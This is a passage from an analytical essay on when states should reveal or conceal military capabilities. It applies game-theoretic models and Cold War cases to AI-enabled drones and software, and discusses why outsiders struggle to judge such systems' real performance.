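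Green and Long use CANOPY WING as an example of a capability to hide. According to East German intelligence sources, this was an American programme of the early 1980s to disrupt Soviet military command systems electronically, including those that controlled nuclear forces. Green and Long say that Washington did not signal it because the Soviets could probably have fixed the weaknesses fairly easily, and may have done so by the mid-1980s. The case fits the theory, but the evidence is thin. The secret also seems to have leaked, since the account comes from East German intelligence.

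Green and Long's example of a capability that was safe to reveal comes from 1 September 1983, when a Soviet fighter shot down Korean Air Lines Flight 007, which had strayed into Soviet airspace with 269 people on board. The Reagan administration released intercepted radio messages from the fighter's pilot, which exposed Soviet lies about the incident but also showed that the United States could listen to Soviet air defences. Green and Long argue that the United States lost little by this. The ability to intercept low-level voice traffic was useful but hardly unique, and changing procedures and encryption would have been expensive for a powerful, slow-moving Soviet organisation. Air & Space Forces Magazine quotes the historian Matthew Aid, who describes bad radar data, poorly directed fighters and near-chaos that night. His account is consistent with a slow-moving organisation, though a humiliating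 failure can also speed up reform.

It is less clear whether the White House made this calculation. The National Security Agency, which intercepts foreign communications for the United States, was wary of the administration. Its internal history, *American Cryptology Book IV*, criticizes the White House for using intelligence for foreign policy "regardless of security implications" and gives the airliner tapes as a leading example. Green and Long's two conditions also leave out the risk that a state will lose an ally's cooperation by revealing a shared capability, even if the enemy changes nothing. Listening posts in northern Japan, some of them Japanese, had picked up the shootdown, and an agency newsletter published as The Intercept's *Back in Time* (2019) reports that the affair "significantly" shook the intelligence relationship between the United States and Japan.

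The United States seems to have revealed what stealth aircraft could do while disguising how they worked. The "Farewell Dossier", obtained by French intelligence, showed what Western technology Soviet spies were trying to collect. American officials could therefore tailor false information to what the spies wanted, and one of the deception's architects later wrote that the Pentagon had planted misleading material about stealth. In 1988 the CIA judged that Soviet knowledge of stealth had helped Moscow anticipate the threat and perhaps focus its research, but found no evidence of a Soviet system that could counter stealth.

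Green and Long say only that the deception may have strengthened deterrence. The lack of a countermeasure in 1988 doesn't show that the false information worked, because stealth was hard to counter even for engineers who understood it. The case does show that a state can reveal what a weapon can do while hiding how it works, as Perry tried to do with his "security line" in 1980.

### Showing a weapon to make the rival respond

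Green and Long treat countermeasures mainly as a drawback of revealing a capability, while Mahnken, who heads a defence think-tank in Washington, often treats them as the reason to reveal it. He argues that American spending on bombers during the Cold War exploited the Soviet military's attachment to air defence, and that revealing the F-117 and B-2 stealth aircraft raised Soviet costs further. Rivals can also push the United States to spend on defences. China paraded its DF-21D and DF-26 missiles in 2015 after years of concealing new weapons, and Vladimir Putin presented a set of new nuclear delivery systems in 2018 using digital animation. Mahnken notes that the threat of hypersonic missiles then led the Pentagon to look into new and possibly expensive defences.

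Mahnken suggests five criteria for deciding what to reveal. Two of them divide Green and Long's second condition into how quickly the rival could counter the capability and how much effort this would take. A third is how easily the disclosing state could take the next step. This is similar to uniqueness but concerns future capabilities, since a state with a successor nearly ready loses less by revealing the current one. The other two are how much the rival thinks the capability matters and how the rival's bureaucracy would react. These are important if the goal is to provoke a particular response, but they are hard to judge from outside. Mahnken admits that Americans understand China and Russia today less well than they understood the Soviet Union late in the Cold War.

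Some of Mahnken's proposals involve deception. A state might reveal an abandoned project as if it still had promise, or hint at a breakthrough it has not made, as Nikita Khrushchev did with Soviet missiles in the late 1950s. But Mahnken also advises the United States to be sceptical of Chinese and Russian weapons that look too good to be true, and a competent rival would take the same precaution. A government caught exaggerating will find it harder to benefit from showing a real weapon later.

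Mahnken lists autonomy among the fields where a state might benefit from revealing that a project is further along than rivals thought. The Soviet precedent is an imperfect guide here, because Moscow's air defences could not easily threaten American cities, whereas a rival frightened by an autonomous fleet might build autonomous drones of its own.

Robert Work turned the idea into policy when he was deputy secretary of defence. He argued in a 2015 speech (Work 2015, *Remarks by Defense Deputy Secretary Robert Work*) that deterrence requires better technology, new ways of organising forces to use it, and demonstrations that persuade an enemy that an attack would probably fail. His model was Assault Breaker, a demonstration of precision-guided conventional weapons that he dates to 1977. The Soviets held a large exercise based on what they thought had happened, and within five years the head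 of their General Staff had concluded that such weapons could stop a Soviet offensive as effectively as small nuclear ones. Work says that this "unquestionably" helped to end the Cold War, a strong claim from an official who was seeking support for a similar programme built around AI and autonomy.

The following year he summarised the policy in a sentence that Green and Long quote: "We will reveal for deterrence, and we will conceal for war-fighting advantage." The slogan does not specify which capabilities to reveal and which to conceal, and many could serve either purpose. Green and Long try to fill that gap with their conditions.

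### Copying, partial disclosure and practice

In *Correspondence*, an exchange with Green and Long, Allison, Herzog and colleagues (2020) point to the risk of technological diffusion. A rival that copies the autonomous fleet's software does not stop the original from working, so the disclosure would seem harmless under a test that covers only countermeasures. Other states may copy the software too, including some that the demonstration was not meant to impress. Green and Long's framework can account for this if "response" includes imitation, but it would then imply keeping more capabilities secret.

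Showing only the effect gives others less to copy, though knowing that something works already helps them imitate it. Secrets can also be stolen. In the podcast with Long, the former NATO official E.J. Herold says that China's J-20 fighter benefited from months of access to data stolen from Lockheed Martin, the maker of the American F-35. Long answers that it is unclear how much the thieves learned beyond the aircraft's basic shape, and that a state that knows about a break-in can plant false data. He also concedes that he and Green never found a satisfactory way to account for a state's ability to keep secrets in their theory. The Walker case shows how much that omission matters, since the most important disclosure in their main example was involuntary.

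Holmes objects that a state can reveal part of a capability and conceal the rest. A navy could show that it can hit ships accurately at a certain range while withholding the technical details of the missile, its sensors and its fire control. This refines Green and Long's argument more than it refutes it, because they had already described partial disclosure in their account of stealth. Citing the strategist Edward Luttwak, Holmes also warns that appearances can mislead outsiders. Soviet warships carried their missiles, guns and antennae on deck and looked formidable, while American ships kept better missiles inside their hulls and looked dull. Software is at an even greater disadvantage because it doesn't change how a drone looks.

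Holmes also objects that secrecy prevents realistic practice, especially with the capabilities that Green and Long most want to hide. He cites Rear Admiral Bradley Fiske, who argued a century ago that only an expert user can get the most out of a fighting machine. An estimate of what a state would lose by revealing an untested weapon should therefore allow for the chance that the weapon is worth less than the state thinks.

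Green and Long see a similar problem among planners. Only people with special clearance can know about the most secret American programmes, and most players may lack that clearance even in classified war games. The organisers then ask them to trust that an unnamed capability exists and will work, which one participant called "magic pixie dust". Commanders who know a weapon only in this way will plan badly around it. Green and Long propose a single committee with full-time staff to oversee secret programmes across the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies. That could improve decisions about what to reveal, but it would not train the crews.

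### Why silence is not proof of weakness

If strong states can prove their strength, a rival might reasonably conclude that a silent state is weak. The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom developed this argument in 1981 for sellers who know the quality of their goods. To apply it to drones, suppose that 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90 per cent of a state's fleet can get through jamming, and that outsiders think each figure equally likely. The state can prove its figure at no cost and cannot fake it. The rival will concede one of 100 disputed points for each per cent of the fleet it expects to get through.

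If every state stayed silent, the rival would expect a strength of 50, so states with 70 or 90 would do better by proving their strength. Once they have, a silent state must have 10, 30 or 50. The rival then expects 30 from a silent state, so the state with 50 also prefers to disclose. That leaves 10 and 30, which average 20, so the state with 30 discloses too. Only the state with 10 stays silent, and the rival can infer its strength from that. Economists call this unravelling.

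Disclosure stops early if it lets the rival develop effective countermeasures. Suppose these reduce the value of a disclosed fleet by 25 points. The state with 90 still discloses, because it gets 65 instead of the 50 it would get by staying silent. The average among the silent states then falls to 40, so the state with 70 discloses to get 45. The average falls again to 30, but the state with 50 would get only 25 by disclosing, so it stays silent. If disclosure instead halved a fleet's value, the strongest state would get 45 by disclosing first and 50 by staying silent with the others, so no state would disclose.

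Unravelling also assumes that the rival knows the state has something to disclose. Suppose there is an even chance that a state has never tested its fleet against heavy jamming. The average untested fleet is still worth 50. States with good results will publish them, but those with results of 10 or 30 can now hide among the untested, so the rival should expect a silent state's fleet to be worth about 41 instead of 10. If strong states also have a reason to keep quiet because disclosure would harm them, the rival cannot infer much from silence.

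If the project itself is secret, the rival may not notice that the first state is keeping quiet. Suppose the rival thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that the first state has software giving it a 70 per cent chance of victory, and that without the software the state's chance would be 40 per cent. If states with such software always keep quiet, the rival's overall estimate of the first state's chance of victory stays at 41.5 per cent. The rival then underestimates a state that has the software by nearly 30 percentage points, even though it has not interpreted silence as weakness.

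### When proof is free but still not worth giving

Military strength is sometimes easy to prove. Lindsey's *Military Strategy, Private Information, and War* describes the siege of Munfordville, Kentucky, in 1862, where about 24,000 Confederate troops surrounded a much smaller Union force. The Union commander, John Wilder, had already refused to surrender to opponents who claimed to be overwhelmingly strong. This time he asked to see for himself, and a Confederate general let him ride along the lines and count the guns. Wilder surrendered without another battle.

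Wilder was surrounded and could do little with what he learned. An opponent with time to redeploy could use the same information to defend itself better. In Lindsey's model of this problem, giving proof uses no resources and the proof is completely believable, but a state that gives it loses the advantage of surprise. One side has private information about two ways to attack, and the other must decide which to guard against.

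In a simple example, an attacker and its enemy dispute a prize worth 100 points, and each side would lose 10 points in a war. The attacker has a good secret plan that would succeed 80 per cent of the time if the enemy guards the wrong approach and 40 per cent of the time if it guards the right one. If the attacker reveals the plan, the enemy will guard the right approach, and the two sides will settle without fighting, which gives the attacker 40 points. If the attacker says nothing and the enemy is equally likely to guard either approach, the attacker can expect 60 − 10 = 50 points from fighting. It therefore keeps the secret and fights, even though it could have proved its strength without any direct loss.

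Weak states sometimes fight in Lindsey's model as well, because their opponents may waste resources guarding against a plan that the weak states do not have. Strong states gain by hiding their plans only if weak states sometimes fight too. If only strong states fought, an enemy would know what was coming as soon as it saw an attack and would guard the right approach. War is most likely in the model when surprise is moderately valuable. If surprise is worth very little, the state that could use it reveals its plan and settles, and if it is worth a great deal, the other side makes a generous offer to avoid the risk.

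Lindsey's main modern example is the 1991 Gulf War. American planners expected about 10,000 casualties from a direct assault on Iraqi forces in Kuwait, and Iraqi leaders apparently expected something similar. The planners preferred a wide sweep through the desert to the west, which they expected to result in 3,000 to 5,000 casualties. Iraq could have learned that this "left hook" was feasible by driving a few vehicles across the desert and buying the satellite navigation receivers that American troops used, most of which were commercial models. But if Iraq had moved its best troops west, the plan would have lost much of its value. Lindsey shows convincingly why Washington would keep quiet, but it is less clear that Iraq would have left Kuwait if it had known.

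The autonomous fleet is close to Lindsey's case, because a rival that knew about the software would choose different defences. Proving the capability would therefore lose the fleet's owner the advantage of surprise, even if it had no other drawback.

### Pretending to be weak

A strong state can go further and act as if it were weak. *Feigning Weakness* (Slantchev, 2009) begins with the Korean War. In the autumn of 1950, after American-led United Nations forces had routed North Korea's army, Washington had to decide whether to advance into the North. It looked for signs that China would intervene and found few. China had not visibly mobilised its economy, prepared Beijing for air raids or sent large numbers of troops across the border. In late November the American command, with more than 440,000 UN troops, still estimated that it faced at most about 70,000 Chinese "volunteers".

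China had moved over 300,000 soldiers into North Korea. They marched along mountain roads, hid during the day and froze when aircraft appeared, and officers could shoot anyone who disobeyed. On 24 November the UN command launched an offensive that was supposed to end the war by Christmas, and the Chinese defeated it. The strategist Thomas Schelling found the secrecy hard to explain, because a conspicuous early entry might have persuaded the Americans to stop. Slantchev answers that American aircraft could have destroyed an exposed army before it fought, and that Washington might have committed more forces if it had known about the Chinese force.

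In his model, a state that may be strong or weak makes a demand of a rival. If the rival rejects it, the rival decides whether to buy extra forces before the two go to war. Suppose these forces would raise the rival's chance of winning by 30 percentage points against a strong state but only 5 against a weak one, and would cost the equivalent of 15 points. They are then worth buying only if the rival thinks the state is more than 40 per cent likely to be strong.

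Suppose there are 90 such states, 54 strong and 36 weak, and all the weak ones make a modest demand. If every strong state made a large demand, each would reveal its strength and face a prepared enemy if talks failed. But if 24 of the strong states also make the modest demand, they are exactly 40 per cent of the 60 states making it, and the rival has no reason to buy extra forces against that group. A strong state that pretends to be weak gives up some of what it could have won in talks, in return for a lower risk of war and a less prepared enemy if war comes. In some versions, the modest settlement is so poor that the strong state makes the demand only because the rival might reject it.

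In Slantchev's model, there is less deception when surprise is more valuable, because a rival that has more to lose from being unprepared will arm on weaker suspicions, which makes pretending to be weak less useful. The model therefore gives states a reason to take the general precautions that could have protected Russia's bombers in 2025.

Some historians of the Korean War think China gave credible warnings that Washington wrongly dismissed. Others think China wanted to fight, in which case its secrecy needs no special explanation. Slantchev rejects both views. Lindsey points to a limit in Slantchev's model: if strong states could prove their strength without giving anything up, they would do so and the danger of war would disappear. Adam Meirowitz and Anne Sartori reach a similar result for secret arming. Lindsey's own model doesn't have this limit, because an enemy that learns of a state's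 strength fights differently. Korea still shows the danger of drawing conclusions from a rival's silence. American officials interpreted the lack of visible preparation as weakness, which was reasonable given their false assumption that a strong China would want them to know its strength.

### Three AI capabilities

Green and Long did not design their conditions for AI, but the conditions can help sort its military uses. The table applies them to three capabilities. The placements are reasoned judgments, not findings, and a government that knew its own alternatives and its rival's weaknesses might place the capabilities differently.

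| Capability | Could the owner replace it? | Could the rival counter it cheaply? | What the conditions suggest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drones that fly through jamming | Partly, with missiles, artillery or drones guided by cable | Not the capability as a whole, but perhaps a particular navigation method | Show the effect, hide the method |
| Software flaws found by AI | Yes, if the system keeps finding more | Usually, once the rival knows the flaw | Hide most flaws, perhaps sacrifice one as proof |
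| AI planning tools | Largely, with more staff and more time | Not by a simple repair, though false data might mislead them | Little need to hide that they exist |

The owner could fly some of the drones through heavy jamming in front of foreign observers without explaining how they navigate. The rival would learn that jammers are not enough, and would need time and money to replace them. But physical defences can sometimes be built quickly. Russia built bunkers and shelters at one airfield within about five weeks of Ukraine's attack on its bombers. The case for disclosure is weakest if the owner has no other way to reach defended targets.

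Green and Long's argument implies that a state would normally hide a single software flaw it could exploit. Long notes that a repair can be fairly quick and cheap once the defender knows about the flaw, although organisations do not always install it. A system that finds flaws in large numbers makes each one replaceable, so its owner could reveal one serious flaw to show that it probably has others. The rival might then search its own software with a similar system and close flaws that it was never told about, in which case the owner could lose far more than the flaw it revealed. This would be most dangerous for a state whose undisclosed flaws were all of the same type.

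Planning tools help a state's own officers compare options, assign aircraft or move supplies. Most of their value does not depend on exploiting a rival's weakness, so a state should lose little by revealing that it has them. It should still protect details of what data the tools use and how they weigh it, because a rival could try to distort their output with decoys or corrupted data. Persuading a rival that the tools are good is much harder, because an exercise can show that a staff produced a plan in ten minutes instead of ten hours, but not that the plan would have worked against an enemy.

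## Why AI and drone autonomy are hard to assess from outside

A state gains by hiding a military capability only if its rivals cannot discover it on their own. During the Cold War, analysts counted Soviet missile silos in American satellite photographs. Satellites cannot photograph software, but the people who build and use it buy chips, hire engineers, sign contracts and leave wreckage on battlefields. A rival can learn a lot from these traces about how much AI equipment a state has, but much less about how well it works.

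### Telling military from civilian

*Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe 2023) compares 24 military technologies on two dimensions to explain why states have limited some of them by treaty and not others. "Distinguishability" is how easily an observer can tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones. It depends on what the technology looks like, how it is developed and deployed, and how quickly it could be converted from one use to the other. "Integration" is how widely the armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. It tends to be high when each extra unit is cheap.

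Vaynman and Volpe use integration, or how widely a country uses a technology, mainly to explain why governments resist inspections. An inspector checking a widely used technology will see many unrelated secrets. Integration also matters for spying, because wider use creates more innocent activity that can hide a military project.

Long-range missiles became easier to distinguish from space rockets. In 1962 American intelligence had located the main Soviet space-launch facilities but struggled to separate the space programme from the missile programme, because the two shared boosters and launch sites. By the late 1960s the Soviets were putting their missiles in hardened silos, while their space rockets grew larger and kept flying from well-known sites. In a 1971 estimate, American analysts could easily tell the two apart. Vaynman and Volpe attribute this to growing differences between the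 rockets and say better satellites had little to do with it.

Biotechnology is much harder to assess from outside. Some biological agents are microscopic, and a laboratory can use the same equipment to make a vaccine or a weapon. Since the rise of molecular biology in the 1950s, the technology has also spread through medicine, farming and industry. An analyst who finds a new fermentation plant learns very little about whether its owner is making weapons.

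Drones have moved towards the biotechnology end. Vaynman and Volpe date the change to 2006, when the US aviation regulator issued its first commercial drone licence. By 2019 it had issued more than 1.1 million. Also in 2006, American agencies removed the weapons and advanced sensors from the Predator, a military drone, so that they could use it for domestic surveillance and disaster relief. Vaynman and Volpe acknowledge that this classification fits some drones better than others. A quadcopter that drops grenades has a civilian equivalent, but a stealthy combat drone as big as a fighter jet does not.

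They expect military AI to resemble civilian AI even more closely, with any sign of its purpose hidden in the code. They also rate semiconductors and high-performance computers as hard to distinguish and highly integrated. A data centre is about as easy to find as a missile silo, but its owner could use the same machines to train a chatbot one week and a target-recognition model the next.

The two dimensions do not cover how well a weapon performs, which is what a rival facing the autonomous fleet most needs to know. A silo is plainly military, but a photograph of it does not show how accurate the missile inside is. Missile flight tests helped fill that gap, because each superpower could track the other's launches and intercept the missiles' radio signals. Drone software developers can do much of their testing in a simulator, where a rival has no flights to track or radio signals to intercept.

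### The same drone with different software

The two example fleets looked identical by assumption, but some real drones are nearly as hard to tell apart. CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* describes the V2U, a small Russian attack drone with a range of 40 to 60 kilometres. The V2Us that Ukraine intercepted in June and July 2025 contained modems for mobile networks, so an operator could have been communicating with them. Those intercepted in October and November had no modem or any other external link. Ukrainian specialists discovered this difference by opening the wreckage, but a soldier watching a V2U approach could hardly have known which version it was.

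Software can also change after the aircraft is delivered. In June 2026 the US Air Force gave Anduril and General Atomics contracts to build its first "drone wingmen", uncrewed jets meant to fly alongside piloted fighters. Six other companies are competing to develop the autonomy software (Novelly, 2026, *Anduril, General Atomics get Air Force contracts to build first drone wingmen*). When the software comes separately, its owner can replace it without changing the airframe. An update could change a whole fleet's capabilities overnight, without a new production line or shipment for a rival to notice.

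Steckler (2026), in *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military*, cites an estimate that AI-assisted navigation raises the share of drones reaching their targets from 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent. A rival that counted exactly a thousand drones but did not know which software they carried could therefore expect anywhere from 100 to 800 to arrive. Steckler adds that the strikes are still imprecise, so fewer would do serious damage.

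### Why a good test score may not win a battle

Even a rival that stole a drone fleet's software and test results would not know how the fleet would perform in war. Steckler, a former US Army aviation officer, reports that the best object-detection models on drone-sized computers perform about 30 per cent worse than their laboratory versions. Drones also have to see through rain, dust and smoke, and their targets try to fool them. US Marines once fooled an AI-equipped camera by posing as trees or hiding in cardboard boxes. Russian and Ukrainian troops use inflatable decoys and heat-masking cloaks, and China is reportedly training soldiers in "counter-AI warfare".

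A high test score can be misleading. Suppose a drone's software correctly classifies 95 per cent of military vehicles and 95 per cent of other objects. In a test where half the pictures show military vehicles, 95 per cent of the objects it flags will be military vehicles. Now suppose the drone searches a district with 200 possible targets, only four of which are military vehicles. On average it will flag 3.8 of those four, but also 9.8 of the other 196, so only about 28 per cent of the objects it flags will be military vehicles. The usefulness of the same software therefore depends on how many tractors and delivery vans are around, and on how many decoys the enemy puts out.

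Training data limits performance too. The latest dataset from Waymo, the American robotaxi company, covers more than 500,000 hours of driving where its cars operate, yet the cars still need remote human help in difficult situations. Armed forces rarely have similar data for the places where they may fight. An American firm, Enabled Intelligence, plans to use 500,000 hours of drone footage from Ukraine to train AI for drones (Hale, 2026, *'Half a million hours of Ukraine conflict drone footage' to be used*). This should help with Russian vehicles in Ukrainian fields but would probably help less with ships in the Taiwan Strait, and an outsider who knew only the number of hours could not tell how much less.

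Outsiders also can't judge a military AI system by its output alone. Maven is the Pentagon's AI targeting system. An American intelligence official quoted by Steckler said that computer vision raised the number of targets it could process from fewer than 100 a day to 1,000, and that adding Anthropic's Claude model raised it to 5,000. The United States struck more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days of its war with Iran. Steckler argues that these strikes did not bring strategic success, and compares them with the huge number of bombing sorties in Vietnam.

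The owner may misjudge its own system for the same reasons. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official quoted by TechSpot, says it is hard to verify that military AI models behave reliably and securely, given that civilian models sometimes fail at online shopping. American drones with multimillion-dollar backing struggled when they first reached Ukraine, which their makers presumably did not expect, although some later versions did well.

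This complicates the bargaining argument in the first section, which depends on the first state knowing its own strength. A state that has never fought with its software has only an uncertain estimate of how well it will perform, so it cannot prove its strength to a rival. If its commanders rely on a developer's optimistic tests while the rival assumes that new software usually disappoints, the two sides can disagree widely about that strength even if neither is hiding anything decisive.

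### Small models on board and large models by radio

Most current drone software does one narrow job, such as recognising vehicles. *General-Purpose AI and the Future of Drone Autonomy in Contested Environments* (2026), a paper from the research organisation Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), examines whether general-purpose AI, the kind behind chatbots, could let drones handle more complicated missions. It assesses what such models can do on drones today, including how fast they respond and how much memory and power they need, then uses trends in model efficiency to forecast when a model as good as today's best could fit on a drone.

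GovAI finds that general-purpose models cannot yet match human drone operators. Small models respond quickly but cannot handle many complex battlefield decisions. Large models can reason about context, but they have not proved reliable in changing conditions and are too slow for many tasks. If a model took three seconds to answer, a drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour would travel about 83 metres before receiving the answer.

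A military can run a large model in a data centre or a vehicle and connect the drone to it by radio. The drone then has access to better judgement, but only while the link works, and the enemy can jam or exploit the link. A model on the drone avoids this weakness but has to run on a light computer with a small battery. Daniels (2026), in *AI and autonomy in contested operations*, advises the US military to presume that most of its future operations will have poor connections or none. GovAI expects armed forces to combine the two approaches, and to put the most sophisticated autonomy first on linked drones and on small numbers of large, expensive ones.

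GovAI forecasts that, if current hardware limits and efficiency trends hold, models as capable as today's best won't fit on most drones for at least one to three years. To illustrate with made-up figures, suppose one of today's best models needs 200 gigabytes of memory and a drone's computer has 16. The memory needed must fall by a factor of 12.5, or a little over three and a half halvings. If better training methods halve the memory needed for the same performance every six months, an equally capable model will fit in just under two years, but if each halving takes ten months, it will take about three years.

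The forecast covers only when a drone could carry such a model. GovAI points out that, to be useful in combat, the model would also have to respond faster and perform better on drone tasks. By the time today's best models fit on a drone, data centres will probably be running better ones, so militaries will still be tempted to connect drones to them by radio.

Where a drone's AI model runs also affects what outsiders can observe. A drone that depends on a distant model has to transmit radio signals, which a rival can detect, while one that runs everything on board may send none. But a drone that sends no radio signals is not necessarily autonomous, because Russia and Ukraine also fly many drones on fibre-optic cables that carry the pilot's commands.

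### What drones could do in late 2026

Kryzhanivska (2026), in *Ukraine Drone Brief*, reports that Russian drones with autonomous guidance struck Kyiv on 2 December 2026, and that some Russian designs can find, select and strike targets without an operator. The guidance systems run on cheap hobbyist computers such as the Raspberry Pi 4, or a Chinese equivalent that costs about $100. She also cites the Ukrainian analyst Ivan Luzghin, who thinks Russia is using daytime raids on Kyiv to calibrate its AI guidance and learns the results from videos that residents post online.

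A drone that can find a target without a pilot may still find the wrong one. The Financial Times reported that month that Russia uses AI target detection to get round Ukrainian jamming, which raises the risk of chaotic hits on civilian buildings. Serhii Beskrestnov, an adviser to Ukraine's president, told the newspaper that the standard program makes a jammed drone keep searching for a target until it runs out of fuel, while a different program makes it strike anywhere. Nobody could tell which program a drone was running by looking at its airframe.

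Accounts from earlier in the year disagree about how far autonomy had gone. In April, CSIS concluded that Russia had probably already used a fully autonomous drone, the V2U, in combat. In August, Steckler wrote that all uncrewed systems still needed at least one human pilot. That fits the great majority of drones, but it is hard to reconcile with the V2U, which has no means of receiving a pilot's commands.

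The later V2Us had no modem, which is strong evidence that nobody steered them after launch, though it doesn't show that they chose their targets well. The evidence is weaker for CSIS's most striking example of autonomous group behaviour. In May 2025, seven V2Us reportedly left their planned route after detecting a group of vehicles and civilians, circled, and attacked together. The V2Us that Ukraine recovered in the following two months still had modems, so an operator could have played some part.

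CSIS is more sceptical about the Lancet, another Russian attack drone. Its manufacturer, ZALA Aero, says the Lancet has hit fast-moving Ukrainian naval drones and that improved AI has made its final approach more precise. Ukrainian specialists who studied footage of one such strike thought the flight path looked more like a human pilot's. Video of a successful hit is therefore poor evidence of autonomy, because a good pilot can produce the same result as good software.

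### Traces that reach outsiders

Analysts have several ways to study an AI programme without its owner's help. The table lists the main ones.

| Trace | What a rival can learn | What usually stays unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Chip purchases | Roughly how much computing the state can assemble, and who supplies it | Smuggled chips, and what the chips run |
| Electricity use | The size of a data centre's workload | The purpose of the work |
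| Construction | Where data centres, factories and test ranges are, and when they will open | What happens inside |
| Procurement | Programme names, contractors and sums of money | Classified contracts, and whether the product works |
| Hiring | Which skills a project needs, and how fast it is growing | How good the team is |
| Publications | Which methods the state's researchers have mastered | Training data and unpublished improvements |
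| Wreckage | Parts, and sometimes code | Later versions, and weapons the state has not yet used |
| Leaked documents | Plans, requirements and problems | Whether the plans succeeded |

Computing power is among the easiest of these to estimate. Suppose satellite images of a data centre's substation and cooling equipment suggest that the site can use 100 megawatts. If each AI chip needs 1.5 kilowatts, including its share of cooling and networking, the site could run about 67,000 chips. An error of a fifth in the power estimate would change the chip count by a fifth, which is tolerable for many purposes. But outsiders cannot tell from this estimate which models the chips have trained. Private developers also keep some of their strongest models unreleased, so even a data centre with a known owner may hold capabilities outsiders have never seen.

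A country's estimated computing capacity is also a poor guide to its drone autonomy, which may need little computing. CSIS reports that Russia planned in its AI strategy to raise national computing capacity from 0.073 exaflops to one exaflop (a billion billion calculations a second) by 2030, and did not try to compete with the United States and China in frontier AI. Russia nevertheless fielded the V2U drone, which reportedly runs YOLOv5, a small image-recognition network that anyone can download. Russian developers also adapt published American, French and Chinese models. A rival can study the original models, but not the battlefield images that Russia used to train them further.

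Wreckage gives a more direct view of the weapon. CSIS counted 705 AI-related components in Russian uncrewed systems and found that companies based in the United States had supplied more than half, including 57 per cent of the processors. Ukrainian military intelligence found 93 foreign electronic parts in one new type of Russian jet drone, according to UNITED24 Media's *Russia's New Geran-5 Drone Is Basically a Cruise Missile*. The use of so many ordinary commercial parts helps analysts, because anyone can look up what those parts can do.

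Examining a drone's processor can show the upper limit on what its software can do, but not how close the software comes to that limit. The absence of a powerful processor can be more informative. Specialists who opened Russia's large Orion drone found no computer of the kind advanced onboard AI usually needs, and CSIS concluded that the Orion was a conventionally piloted aircraft with some automated help. Code would reveal more than hardware, as it did when Ukrainian investigators found unencrypted code in a Russian drone's wreckage, but encryption would make it much harder to read.

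Small slips can also connect a weapon to better-documented products. A Lancet operator said in an interview that a feature called "Ira" takes over in the final approach. CSIS found a very similar name, IRRA, in ZALA Aero's descriptions of its civilian drones, where it refers to onboard image-processing software. The similarity suggests, but does not prove, that the military and civilian drones share software. If they do, advertisements for civilian uses such as pipeline monitoring contain useful clues about the Lancet.

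Most of this evidence exists because Russia has used its drones in a long war. CSIS could interview Ukrainian soldiers and follow more than 150 Russian Telegram channels, some closed, where engineers discuss their problems. A state that saves its autonomous fleet for a future war leaves no wreckage for its rivals to examine. Outsiders therefore know far more about the software in Russia's drones than about whatever China or the United States may be holding back.

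### Announcements, leaks and parades

States also reveal parts of their programmes on purpose. In August 2023 Kathleen Hicks, then the US deputy secretary of defence, announced Replicator, a plan to field several thousand cheap autonomous systems within 18 to 24 months to offset China's advantage in numbers. The Pentagon later named some of the drones it had chosen, including the Switchblade 600, which crashes into its target and explodes. It kept others classified, including some meant for use at sea. China therefore knew the programme's purpose, approximate scale and deadline, but not everything it would buy or how well the drones would work together.

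An announced target does not show how many working drones a state has. When the deadline passed in August 2025, press reports suggested that the Pentagon had received hundreds of systems, not thousands. A Chinese analyst who had relied on the target would have overestimated the fleet, but one who dismissed the programme after the missed deadline might have underestimated it, because the public evidence did not include the classified systems.

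Leaks can reveal military AI programmes that a government has not chosen to announce. *The Army Wants to Sic AI Agents on Its Enemies* (Biddle, October 2026) describes documents from US Army Cyber Command about a new programme called ECHOTRIBBLE. The programme is meant to build AI agents (programs that carry out a series of steps on their own) that can move through an adversary's computer systems and "neutralize" targets. One of the documents had gone out to potential contractors. A military that wants help from private companies has to tell them what it needs, and any of those companies can leak the request.

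The documents reveal that the project exists and what the Army hopes it will do. They can't show how well the finished agents will work, because the programme is still what Biddle calls "nascent", and a request to contractors can describe something that nobody ends up building. A rival will also find the project's progress harder to follow than a drone programme's, because cyber agents need no airframes or test ranges. The rival could still prepare by tightening its general network security.

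At China's military parade in Beijing on 3 September 2025, trucks carried several types of jet-powered combat drone and very large uncrewed submarines. Foreign analysts could measure the vehicles from the footage and use the aircraft's shape to judge how stealthy they might be and how much they might carry. The parade was good evidence that China had built full-size vehicles of these kinds and wanted others to take them seriously.

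A drone displayed on a truck is weak evidence of what it can do. It may be a finished weapon, a prototype or a mock-up, and it looks the same whether its software can fly it in combat alongside piloted jets or can barely keep it level. Flights from an operational base would show that the drones work. Repeated exercises with piloted fighters would suggest that crews are learning to use them, but a rival would still have to guess how the drones would behave under jamming.

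A weapon shown in public may be far from working. From 2021, for example, the Russian firm Kronshtadt, which makes the Orion drone, promoted plans for drone swarms, including an uncrewed jet called Grom that would command up to ten smaller drones. At a military exhibition in 2024 it showed only an updated Grom airframe. CSIS found no evidence that anyone had fielded such a swarm, and Ukrainian soldiers it spoke to had not seen one. Since Russia readily tries out unfinished weapons in Ukraine, CSIS infers from the swarm's absence there that it never got beyond a concept, an inference outsiders could not make in peacetime.

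### What can be counted

Outsiders can usually make useful estimates of numbers, computing power and spending. *Ukraine's ground drones complete over 30,000 missions in record month* (Farrell, 2026) reports that Ukrainian ground drones completed more than 30,000 missions in October 2026, compared with 7,511 in January. CSIS cites reports that Russia launched about 2,200 of its cheap Molniya-2 drones and roughly 400 Lancets in September 2025. Such figures can be wrong, and governments often publish them to make an impression, but independent evidence such as factory size, component imports and wreckage can expose large errors. Classified budgets and smuggled chips make estimates of spending and computing power less certain, but the estimates are still useful.

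Software quality, reliability and readiness are much harder to estimate. Farrell's total includes supply runs and evacuations, and it does not show how many vehicles drove themselves. A rival can see that a unit has received new drones and that its crews are training. To judge whether the unit is ready, the rival would need to know how often the software fails, how quickly engineers can fix it, and whether commanders trust it enough to use it. The state that owns the drones may itself have only partial answers, and it has little reason to share them unless it agrees to inspections or to declare its computing.

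A rival that knew the size of an autonomous drone fleet to within 10 per cent could still be wrong by a factor of four or more about how many drones would get through. Analysts may be tempted to count the drones and assume average performance, because this is a reasonable shortcut for most weapons. A tank's performance, for example, varies with its crew and the weather, but only within limits.

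## Stronger systems held by private developers

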